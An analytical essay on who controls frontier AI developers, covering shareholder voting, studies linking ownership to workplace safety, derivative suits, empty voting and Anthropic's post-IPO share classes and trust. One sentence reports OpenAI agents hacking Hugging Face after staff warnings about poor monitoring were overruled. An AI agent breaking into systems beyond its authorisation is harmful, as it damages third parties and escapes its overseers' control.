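But the employees did not have to choose between growth and a known danger, because the board never gave them a detailed reason for its decision. OpenAI's new board later oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Staff who liked Altman, or who thought the directors had behaved incompetently, had reason to sign even if they cared a great deal about safety.

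Employees also had reason to fear that OpenAI would collapse. Most of the staff had threatened to leave, so anyone who stayed might have been left at a company with almost no staff. A mass move to Microsoft would have put the same researchers under an ordinary corporation with no non-profit board above it, so even an employee without equity could have thought reinstating Altman was the safer outcome. Refusing to sign also became more conspicuous as the number of signatures grew.

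Over 90% of the staff signed, so we can't tell from the letter whether the people with the most equity were the keenest to sign. If it turned out that employees with valuable equity signed sooner than recent recruits with almost none, that would support the financial explanation, though long-serving employees may also have been more loyal to Altman. The episode is therefore weak evidence that worker-owners prefer growth to safety, but much better evidence that employees without voting rights can defeat a board if a rich competitor is willing to hire them all.

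Equity can also keep employees quiet. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition. The finding that stock options did not discourage workers from reporting hazards may not apply where a warning could cost an employee millions of dollars.

Employees nevertheless know things that other owners would not. OpenAI's staff warned about poor monitoring months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, and managers overruled them. Staff could elect a committee with the power to halt a model but not to release one, and its members could give up their equity while they served. Employees would then only have to recognise a danger and vote for colleagues they trusted, not vote directly against their own financial interests.

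## Do dispersed shareholders restrain managers on safety?

OpenAI's employees could at least see what was happening inside the company. Most shareholders of a listed company know only what its managers and the press tell them, and each owns so little that finding out more is rarely worth the effort. If millions of such shareholders owned a frontier developer, its managers might in practice not be accountable to anyone.

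### Owners who don't run the company

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means examined the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They concluded that managers controlled 44% of them, because no shareholder owned enough stock to do so. At the telephone company AT&T, the largest holder had less than 1% of the stock. Shareholders bore the financial risk, while managers who owned little stock made the decisions. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership from control. Managers also nominated the candidates for the board, so they largely chose their own supervisors.

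A shareholder who cares only about money will study a proposal before voting if

p × b > c,

where p is the chance that her vote decides the result, b is what she gains if the better side wins, and c is the cost of finding out which side that is. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and a proposal for stricter safety testing would raise its value by 2% by preventing lawsuits. The chances in the table are assumptions.

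| Owner | Holding | Gain if the proposal passes | Chance of deciding the vote | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shareholder | $5,000 | $100 | 1 in 1 million | $0.0001 |
| Very rich shareholder | $50 million | $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |
| Clients of an index fund manager | $70 billion | $1.4 billion | 1 in 10 | $140 million |
| The manager, from a yearly fee of 0.05% | None of its own | $700,000 a year | 1 in 10 | $70,000 a year |

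If an hour spent reading the company's papers costs the small shareholder $30 of her time, it is worthwhile only if she has at least a 30% chance of deciding the vote. The fund manager can afford to read them. But an independent investigation of the company's safety tests might cost $1 million, and the manager would need about 14 years to recover that from an expected gain of $70,000 a year, even though its clients would gain a great deal. Rival funds that hold the stock would also benefit without paying. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue that index fund managers therefore spend far too little on supervising companies.

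The small shareholder's calculation changes if she cares even a little about other people. In the earlier example, the release leaves the world $490 billion worse off, so a one-in-a-million chance of stopping it is worth $490,000 to the world. She should spend the hour if she cares about the world's losses at least 1/16,000 as much as her own. However, an hour of reading will probably not tell her whether a model is dangerous, and if she can only guess, her vote does no good on average.

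### Who casts the votes

American individual investors usually vote about 30% of their shares, according to annual figures from Broadridge, which distributes most of the ballots. Institutions vote roughly 80%. Both rates are far above the 5% turnout typical of DAOs.

Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2019), in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, studied nearly all American ownership and voting records. They found that people vote more when they own more and less when voting is more trouble, as the formula predicts. But some people with almost no chance of affecting the result also vote, which the formula can't explain unless they get something else out of voting. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that from 2015 to 2017, individuals changed the results of as many proposals as the three largest index fund managers did. Individuals were more likely to vote when a stock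 had done badly or a ballot was contested. Small shareholders thus respond to poor returns, but a developer that cuts safety testing may have excellent returns for years.

Index fund managers gain power when individual shareholders don't vote. This helps explain how BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies while holding about a fifth of the shares. Bebchuk and Hirst, who made that estimate in 2019, expected the three managers' share of the votes to reach around 40% within two decades.

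These three managers hold shares in nearly every company that an AI accident might damage, which should make them cautious, but their voting can change quickly with politics. BlackRock supported 47% of shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters in the year to June 2021 and about 4% three years later. It said that many of the newer proposals were too prescriptive or had no economic merit. Meanwhile, Republican politicians had attacked it for considering climate change and withdrawn state money from its funds. Relying on index funds to oversee AI means relying on the judgement of a few dozen people at three companies that have reason to avoid controversy.

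### Scrutiny and pressure

Listing on a stock market gives a company dispersed owners, but it also exposes it to scrutiny from reporters, regulators and financial analysts. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) finds that this scrutiny makes workplaces safer. Its online appendix gives averages of 8.4 injuries per 100 full-time workers at listed companies and 9.1 at private ones. Listed companies had 1.4 fewer injuries per 100 workers across about 194,000 annual workplace records, adjusted for industry, state and size. The difference was 1.8 when the same workplace was compared with and without a listed parent.

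When a local newspaper closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. Regulators also made more unscheduled inspections of listed companies and fined them more heavily for violations. Claire Liang, one of the paper's researchers, says in Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours* that reporters and regulators have limited time, so they concentrate on well-known companies.

In this study, outsiders therefore provide most of the restraint, and none of it depends on shareholder votes. This restraint would also add less at a frontier developer than at an obscure manufacturer, because reporters already follow OpenAI and Anthropic closely.

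Financial analysts can push managers toward safety or away from it. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, and more discussion of safety when those companies present their earnings. But analysts also publish earnings forecasts, and a company's shares can fall sharply if it misses them by a cent.

Accounting professors Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. They compared companies that met their earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, and so had probably strained to reach it, with companies that missed it or beat it by more. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, about 1 worker in 24 was injured in the first group, compared with 1 in 27 in the second.

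*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (Caskey and Ozel, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that injury rates were roughly 12% higher at companies that just met or beat analysts' earnings forecasts than at other companies. Injuries were higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes safety training, and where each employee produced more. An AI developer can create the same pressure without being on the stock market. When OpenAI employees warned managers about poor monitoring, the managers cited the release schedule.

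The effect was weaker where injuries were expensive for the company. Injury rates at the companies under pressure were more than 6% lower where unions were strong, and 4.8% lower in states with high insurance premiums for workers' injuries. Companies that depended on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record, also did better. A government that wanted to protect AI safety from quarterly targets could likewise, for example, refuse to buy models from a developer that had concealed an incident.

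Private equity firms, which buy whole companies and usually sell them within several years, remove the quarterly forecasts. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) followed 13,452 workplaces belonging to 244 listed American companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. Compared with similar workplaces in the same industries, annual injuries fell by 11% to 15% over the four years after the buyout. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so underreporting doesn't fully explain the decline.

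The improvement was larger at companies that many analysts had followed or that had many short-term institutional shareholders. This suggests that pressure for quick results had been causing some injuries, although Cohn and colleagues call that conclusion speculative. Executives they interviewed also credited closer monitoring throughout the company. The new owners had a financial reason to reduce injuries, since companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way to sell.

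Workplaces became safer with a listed parent, but also when private equity took their parent off the market. This apparent conflict probably arises partly because "private" covers very different owners. A private equity firm has a large enough stake to make investigation worthwhile and expects a future buyer to inspect the safety record, whereas a small private company may have no owner who collects safety data.

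### When the owner doesn't pay for the harm

Private equity owners had a much worse effect in American nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) used records of 4.2 million short-stay patients from 2000 to 2017, when private equity firms bought 1,674 nursing homes in 128 deals. Going to one of these homes made a patient 11% more likely to die during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

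A simple comparison shows deaths only about 2% higher. It misses most of the increase because the homes admitted healthier patients after the buyouts, which hid the decline in care. Gupta and colleagues therefore relied on people's tendency to choose a nursing home near where they live. Patients who go to a private equity home because it is the closest are not systematically healthier than other patients, so a difference in their death rates is probably due to the home.

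The new owners cut hours per patient by 3% for the assistants who provide most daily care, while interest payments on the homes' debts more than tripled. They kept more registered nurses for the sickest patients. Patients had little power to object, since they are often too ill to compare homes, and the government pays 75% of the average home's revenue. A nursing home loses almost no money when a patient dies two months after going home, whereas an employer pays for a factory worker's injury through insurance premiums, fines and lost production.

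Pollution follows a similar pattern. A 2022 study described in UCLA Anderson Review found that American companies released about 15% more toxic material in quarters when they were close to missing their earnings forecasts than in quarters when the forecast was out of reach or easily beaten. The people living downwind had no contract with the companies and often didn't know that the pollution had increased.

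American nuclear reactors became safer, if anything, after passing to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets, even though the victims of a major accident would mostly be strangers. From the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors passed to such companies from utilities with regulated prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with those that didn't change hands, and found that fires, unplanned power changes and workers' exposure to radiation all fell, although the reactors produced more electricity.

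Hausman's summary (2014) attributes the improvement to the new owners' financial incentives. A running reactor earned its new owner large profits, and an inspector could shut it down, so an unsafe reactor was expensive. A utility with regulated prices could pass many of its costs on to customers. The improvement is disputed. In *Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect became statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. Neither side found that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

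| What changed | Who was at risk | What harm cost the owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private equity bought listed companies | Workers | Premiums, fines, lost production | Injuries fell 11% to 15% |
| Private equity bought nursing homes | Patients | Very little | Deaths rose 11% |
| Companies came close to missing forecasts | People living nearby | Little, unless a regulator noticed | Toxic releases rose about 15% |
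| Competitive companies bought reactors | Workers and people living nearby | Long, expensive shutdowns | Safety stayed the same or improved |

Owners protected people whose injuries cost the owners money. A stronger interest in profit made companies more careful in factories, and perhaps in reactors, but less careful where someone else paid for the injuries.

An AI developer today is more like a nursing home than a nuclear reactor. Its customers cannot judge how well it tested a model, much of the harm from misuse falls on third parties, and no inspector visits routinely. A government can impose a costly shutdown, as the order that took Anthropic's models off the market in June showed. But the threat of a shutdown makes owners careful only if they expect bad safety work to lead to one, and in Anthropic's case the government gave no written evidence.

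### Rare disasters

None of these studies measures the risk of a catastrophe, as Hausman acknowledges about her own. The closest evidence comes from coal mines. US inspectors visit every underground coal mine at least four times a year and classify each violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) uses these records to follow 4,257 mines, some of which passed from private to listed companies or belonged to companies that went public.

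After a mine became part of a listed company, violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%, while those highly likely to cause one did not increase. Deaths rose by 0.097 per mine per year, or about one extra death per mine every ten years. The average for the whole sample was one every 45 years. The mines also produced 13.2% more coal per hour, worth about $3.2 million a year in profit at an average mine, or roughly $33 million to shareholders for each additional death.

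Gilje and Wittry think managers took risks they expected to get away with. All of the increase came in years when coal prices were falling. Dispersed shareholders cannot easily tell then whether profits are down because of the market or because of bad management, so a manager who fears for his job may cut corners on safety where nobody will notice. A private owner who knows the business would not need profits as proof that the manager is doing well.

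The study covers one industry, and only 68 of the 1,411 parent companies were ever listed. Owners did not choose at random which mines to sell, although safety had not been getting worse before the sales. Mine deaths are so rare that a few more or fewer would noticeably change the estimate. But the study is the only one of these that separates likely accidents from unlikely ones, and the two changed differently. A company can therefore have a good record on ordinary injuries while its risk of a disaster grows.

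Shareholders would struggle to notice that cost-cutting had made a disaster more likely, even if they tried. Suppose a company's workers suffer 2,000 injuries a year, and cost-cutting raises that by 12%. The next year's figures show about 2,240 injuries, and the company's insurers charge more. Now suppose the cuts also double the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The chance of going ten years without a disaster falls only from 99% to 98%. The shareholders would see ten years of higher profits and conclude that the managers had been right to make the cuts.

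Even perfectly informed shareholders who cared only about money might accept the extra risk, because limited liability caps their losses no matter how much a disaster harms other people.

The studies of ordinary injuries are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI developer with dispersed ownership would cause a catastrophe. They are better evidence of which conditions make owners careful, and most of those conditions are missing when an accident is rare and harms outsiders. The coal study suggests that dispersed ownership could make such accidents more likely.

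A founder would not necessarily be safer than dispersed shareholders. Listing made mines less safe only near the company's headquarters, where private owners probably knew the miners and their families. A founder in San Francisco resembles the private owner of a distant mine, because the people an AI accident would harm live all over the world.

Inspection mattered more for the listed companies. When the government moved an inspection office further away, violations rose at mines owned by listed companies but not at other mines. The inspectors' records also showed the risk growing before anyone died. No such record of violations exists for frontier developers. California's incident reports may become a partial substitute, but they depend on developers noticing and reporting incidents.

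### Winning seats on the board

Dispersed shareholders can occasionally replace directors. In December 2020, Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that owned about $40 million of Exxon's stock (roughly 0.02%), began a campaign against the oil company, which lost $22 billion that year. Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon had invested badly and was unprepared for a shift away from fossil fuels. In May 2021, the firm's candidates won three of the twelve board seats, with support from large pension funds and, for at least some of the candidates, from BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street.

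Engine No. 1 reportedly spent about $12.5 million on the campaign. To recover this from its own stake, the firm would have needed the campaign to raise Exxon's share price by 31%. The firm did gain a great deal of publicity, which a new investment firm needs, but few investors will spend so much when almost all of the benefit goes to other shareholders.

A shareholder could try the same approach to make an AI developer safer, without owning much of the company. But the campaign took almost six months, and Exxon's poor returns gave shareholders a financial reason to support it. A developer that was cutting corners and earning record profits would be a much harder target. A founder with a majority of the votes could ignore such a campaign.

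New directors may also change less than their supporters hope. Exxon later set a goal of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from its own operations by 2050, but in 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion.

### Suing the directors

A small shareholder can sometimes sue directors even if a founder controls every vote. In a derivative suit, the shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The courts of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, have allowed such suits over failures of oversight since the 1996 *Caremark* case. The shareholder has to show that directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a system for reporting important risks or by knowingly ignoring warnings from such a system.

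Shareholders almost always lost these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because the board allegedly had no food safety committee and no regular process for receiving reports on food safety. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

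Boeing's shareholders used the same argument after two 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss safety regularly. After a judge allowed the case to proceed in 2021, the directors settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the victims' families. The settlement was about 1% of the $20 billion or more that grounding the planes cost Boeing, so the publicity and pretrial disclosures probably worried other boards more than the payment did.

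These cases give AI directors a reason to set up a safety committee and read the reports it receives. The audits promised in the White House accord could strengthen that incentive. If an auditor told a board committee in writing that a developer's monitoring was inadequate and the committee did nothing, a shareholder would have much better evidence of bad faith than Boeing's shareholders had. But a board that meets regularly and keeps careful minutes is fairly safe from this kind of suit even if it makes terrible decisions, because the law punishes only a failure to try.

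Shareholders also have more difficulty winning a suit against directors when no law requires the precaution the directors neglected. Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to break into government agencies, but in 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against the company's directors, partly because the company had not broken any law on cybersecurity. SB 53 may therefore help shareholders as well as regulators, because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A board that knowingly let managers ignore the framework would be tolerating a breach of the law.

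A developer could incorporate in Texas instead of Delaware. Since 2025, Texas has allowed listed companies to set a minimum holding of up to 3% of the stock for bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion. A developer that adopted the full limit would take away the right to bring these suits from nearly all of its small shareholders, though they could try to combine their holdings. Derivative suits also come after the harm, and the Boeing case took more than two years from the first crash to a settlement.

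### Votes without a stake

Shareholders' votes are supposed to reflect their interest in the company's success, but investors can acquire votes without a matching interest. The legal scholars Henry Hu and Bernard Black named this "empty voting" in 2006. The simplest way to do it is to borrow shares just before the record date, when a company determines who may vote, and return them just afterwards. In 2002, the investment firm Laxey Partners owned about 1% of the UK property company British Land but borrowed enough shares to vote more than 9% at its annual meeting.

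An investor can also buy shares and offset the risk with derivatives, contracts that pay if the shares fall. In 2004, the drug company Mylan agreed to buy a rival, King, at a high price. The hedge fund Perry owned King shares and would profit if the purchase went through. It bought 9.9% of Mylan and hedged the whole stake, so it could vote for the deal without losing money on those shares if Mylan overpaid. The companies later abandoned the merger.

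The same technique would work at an AI developer with dispersed shareholders. Suppose an investor owns $10 billion of stock in a chip maker whose shares will rise 3% if the developer goes ahead with a huge training run. He buys $5 billion of the developer's shares, hedges them completely and votes for directors who favour the run. If they win and approve the run, he gains $300 million, less the cost of hedging, no matter what happens to the developer. An investor who would profit if the developer failed could vote for the least competent candidates.

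Susan Christoffersen and three colleagues found in 2007 that share lending increased on record dates, but that borrowers paid on average nothing extra for the vote. They suggested this was because shareholders who know little about a question are happy to let better-informed investors decide it. Such lending could help safety if the borrower were an expert worried about a model, but lenders seldom know who will use their votes or why.

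Capturing a company this way would usually take longer than capturing a DAO. Winning a corporate vote brings board seats or approval of a merger, but does not automatically hand over money or model weights. The new directors would also owe the company legal duties that courts could enforce. The Golden Boys needed only one proposal to take $24 million from Compound, but someone who captured a developer's board would still have to persuade its managers and staff to carry out harmful orders.

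Index and pension funds are among the largest lenders of shares, and could prevent much of this by recalling their shares before an important vote. But they would lose lending fees, and the manager in the earlier example could expect to earn only $70,000 a year from its votes.

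## What can public shareholders of AI companies decide today?

Borrowing shares to win a vote would be pointless at Anthropic, because its founders hold a voting majority that nobody can buy. Its stock began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Investors paid about $94 billion for shares that give them a claim on the profits and voting rights that will rarely change a result.

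### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before listing, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, with at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
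| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg, or about 1.7 billion in total, so they would have more votes than everyone who bought in the offering even without the Class F share.

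Class N stock keeps large companies from gaining votes through their investments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%. Google also develops rival models, so its lack of votes removes an obvious risk of capture.

But business partners can influence a developer through contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A developer that needs to reach a revenue target has a reason to release its next model on time, regardless of who holds the votes. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

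### Electing a director

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the general vote fills three of them. If a pension fund nominated an AI safety expert for one of the three and every Class A holder supported her, she would get 49.9% of the votes and lose. According to the filing, Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair, hold two of the three seats. Public shareholders therefore can't remove either of them.

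The trust elects the other four directors, although one of those seats needs additional approval. It has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The four in office were Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Three trustees, none of them elected by shareholders, can therefore choose most of the board.

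In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, calls Anthropic's reliance on its trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

The trust also has to use its powers promptly. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so he could have decided the matter if the three trust-elected directors had opposed a plan and the other three had supported it.

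### Taking away the trust's powers

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reads Anthropic's S-1 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

The filing's summary of the share classes does not show that founders and employees can overrule the trust in ordinary votes. Only the Class T share can elect or remove the trust's four directors, so the founders' 50.1% does not count in that election, and the employees' Class E shares carry no general votes. Any power to overrule the trust would have to come from a special procedure for changing its rights. The summary's wording leaves room for one, since the trust "generally" has its powers and employees vote on "certain limited matters". In September, before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described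 the employee shares as planned "tie-breaker votes" on some corporate issues.

Anthropic's original design included such a procedure. A supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). This was a failsafe in case the trustees acted badly, and the required supermajority was to grow over time. The charter in force just before the listing contained no such override. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public in early October.

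The Class F share would turn such a failsafe from a protection for investors into mainly a tool for the founders. If an amendment needs 75% of the general vote and Class F counts towards it, the founders start with 50.1% and need only half of the Class A votes. If the requirement is 85%, they need 70% of them. The other shareholders could not reach either threshold without the founders, even if they voted unanimously.

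Mowshowitz is therefore plausibly right that founders and staff could rewrite the trust's powers, but this does not mean they can reverse a particular decision by the trust's directors. The possibility of a rewrite could still make the trustees cautious. OpenAI's employees defeated a board in 2023 without any votes, and Anthropic's employees would have some votes from the start of such a dispute.

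### Delaying a release

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff find on a Friday that a new model can help criminals break into hospital networks, and the chief executive still wants to release it on Monday. Public shareholders could do nothing in time except sell their shares. The trustees could not order a delay either, because the IPO filing denies them authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

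The board can overrule the chief executive, so four of the seven directors could order a delay by telephone over the weekend if someone told them about the danger. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to leave such a decision to the board. Unless an internal company rule requires this, the directors might learn of the danger only after the release.

The trustees could dismiss directors who ignored the danger. That threat may influence decisions for years, but finding new directors takes much longer than a weekend. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes a similar division of labour. The trust is meant to ensure that leaders have reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first, and is not expected to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

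OpenAI has clearer rules for this situation. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the initial decision, so the committee has to intervene to stop a release.

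### When founders disagree or leave

The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four of them can cast the whole 50.1% even if the other three disagree. If no majority forms, for example because three are in favour, three are opposed and one abstains, the share's votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A vote. A 60–40 split among Class A holders then becomes a 60–40 result overall. Ordinary shareholders have real influence only in this situation, and even then the founders' own Class A shares count in the split.

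Founders lose their place in the group if they die, quit, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report. The Class F share ends once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Until then, departures concentrate control, because directing the share takes four members out of seven but only two out of three.

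The group of founders with the Class F vote never included everyone who started Anthropic. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company still considers it fair to call Mann a co-founder, although he has no part in the vote.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders can give away 98% of their shares and keep their voting power. At the offering price, the 2% they must retain would be worth about $400 million per founder, or $2.8 billion for all seven. The whole company was worth roughly $1.4 trillion at that price, so the founders could control half of its general votes while holding about 0.2% of its value.

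When the Class F share ends, the Class A holders will elect three directors and the trust will still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then. The trust's share of the board would not grow, but it would no longer face a united group of founders with a majority of the general vote.

### Is it safer to insulate managers from the market?

Anthropic tells investors that it may make decisions that reduce the value of their shares. It has already restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and it has not built image or video generators, which would take computing power from its research. A board that shareholders could replace would find it harder to defend such choices after a bad quarter. The research on workplace injuries and coal mines supports this concern, because some listed companies cut corners on safety when their profits disappointed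 investors.

The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. This would cut a founder's stake from about 1.4% to 0.3% of the company, reducing his financial reason to take risks with other people's safety. The effect would be smaller if he cares how much money his chosen charities receive. A founder can also give away shares without always giving up their votes. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei votes the shares that two charities hold.

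A company insulated from its shareholders still faces competition. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. He says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and would slow down only if the whole industry did. Dispersed shareholders might make the same choice, but because the founders hold a majority, nobody else can make a different one.

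Payments to suppliers also create pressure to release models. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from 30 September 2026, mostly for computing power, and a model it holds back earns nothing towards that bill. The listing eased this pressure by bringing in about $117 billion after fees, enough to cover 20 months of payments at that rate.

Shareholders can identify a real danger to people outside a founder-controlled company and still be unable to make the founder act on it. For years, some Meta shareholders raised the safety of children at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter.

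Investors in founder-controlled technology companies have done well. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points, according to figures from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. This does not show that founder control improves performance, because founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand it. The figures also measure only shareholder returns.

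Critics quoted by NPR expect the listing to test Anthropic's promise to put safety first (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*). If the company breaks that promise, public shareholders will not be able to replace its leaders. They had no say in the plan to give its seven co-founders voting control, because Anthropic asked its earlier shareholders to approve it before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

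### What a listing reveals

A listed company must publish information that a private one can keep secret. If a registration statement contains an important falsehood or omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. This makes a statement in a filing more reliable than the same statement in a blog post.

In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, the point at which AI speeds up AI research. The policy applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

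Nine days later, investors bought the whole offering. The shares closed their second day of trading at $88.91, about 7% above the offering price. Many things affect a share price, but the disclosure did not deter buyers. An investor who cares only about money may welcome it, because faster research could lead to better products. Regulators and independent researchers are more likely to see it as a warning, and they can read it without owning a share.

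Securities law bases disclosure on what a reasonable investor would want to know, so the filings contain far more about money than about safety. The exhibits show that notes of up to $42 billion from the chip supplier Broadcom carry 9% interest. Yet Frazier could not tell from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the difficulty of controlling AI as an ordinary business problem.

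Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) promises a public report every year. The 2026 report assesses the company against goals such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with commentary from the trust. But Anthropic chose the goals and judged its own progress towards them, and the trustees can check that judgement only if the company shows them the evidence.

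### Who controls the other developers?

At Google's parent company, Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin own shares that carry ten votes each, and together they have just over half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of the votes at Meta. SpaceX concentrated power in Elon Musk when it listed earlier in 2026, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan. The OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI but can appoint and remove every director.

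| Developer | Who can choose most of the directors | Fewest people needed |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | 1 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1 |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 2 |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | 3 |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | A majority of its board |

Public shareholders cannot choose a majority of the board at any of these companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic give that power to people who are supposed to represent the public. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, tells Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, attends the company's meetings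 as a non-voting observer.

### Asking for a report

Shareholders who cannot replace directors can still submit proposals for a vote. A proposal usually asks the company to publish a report or adopt a policy, and managers may ignore it even if it wins a majority. In December 2024, about 36% of the votes at Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, supported a proposal for a report on where the company gets its AI training data. Apple's shareholders rejected a similar proposal in February 2025.

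At a company with a controlling founder, the published result hides what other shareholders think. If the founder casts a fraction f of the votes and opposes a proposal that receives a fraction s of all votes, its support among everyone else is

s / (1 − f).

In 2024, a proposal that Meta report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI won about 17% of the votes. Zuckerberg casts roughly two-thirds of the votes at Meta's meetings, because he always votes and many small shareholders do not, so about half of the other votes supported the proposal. A board that wanted to know what its independent shareholders thought would treat this result as a serious warning, but the board is not required to.

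It has become harder for shareholders even to put a request to a vote. In February 2025, the SEC's staff made it easier for companies to leave out proposals on social questions that are not significant to their own business. In November 2025, the staff suspended its review of most requests to exclude proposals until the end of September 2026. Companies had previously asked for the staff's opinion before excluding a proposal, but now they could rely on their own judgement. A shareholder who disagreed had to go to court, which few people would do over a request for a report.

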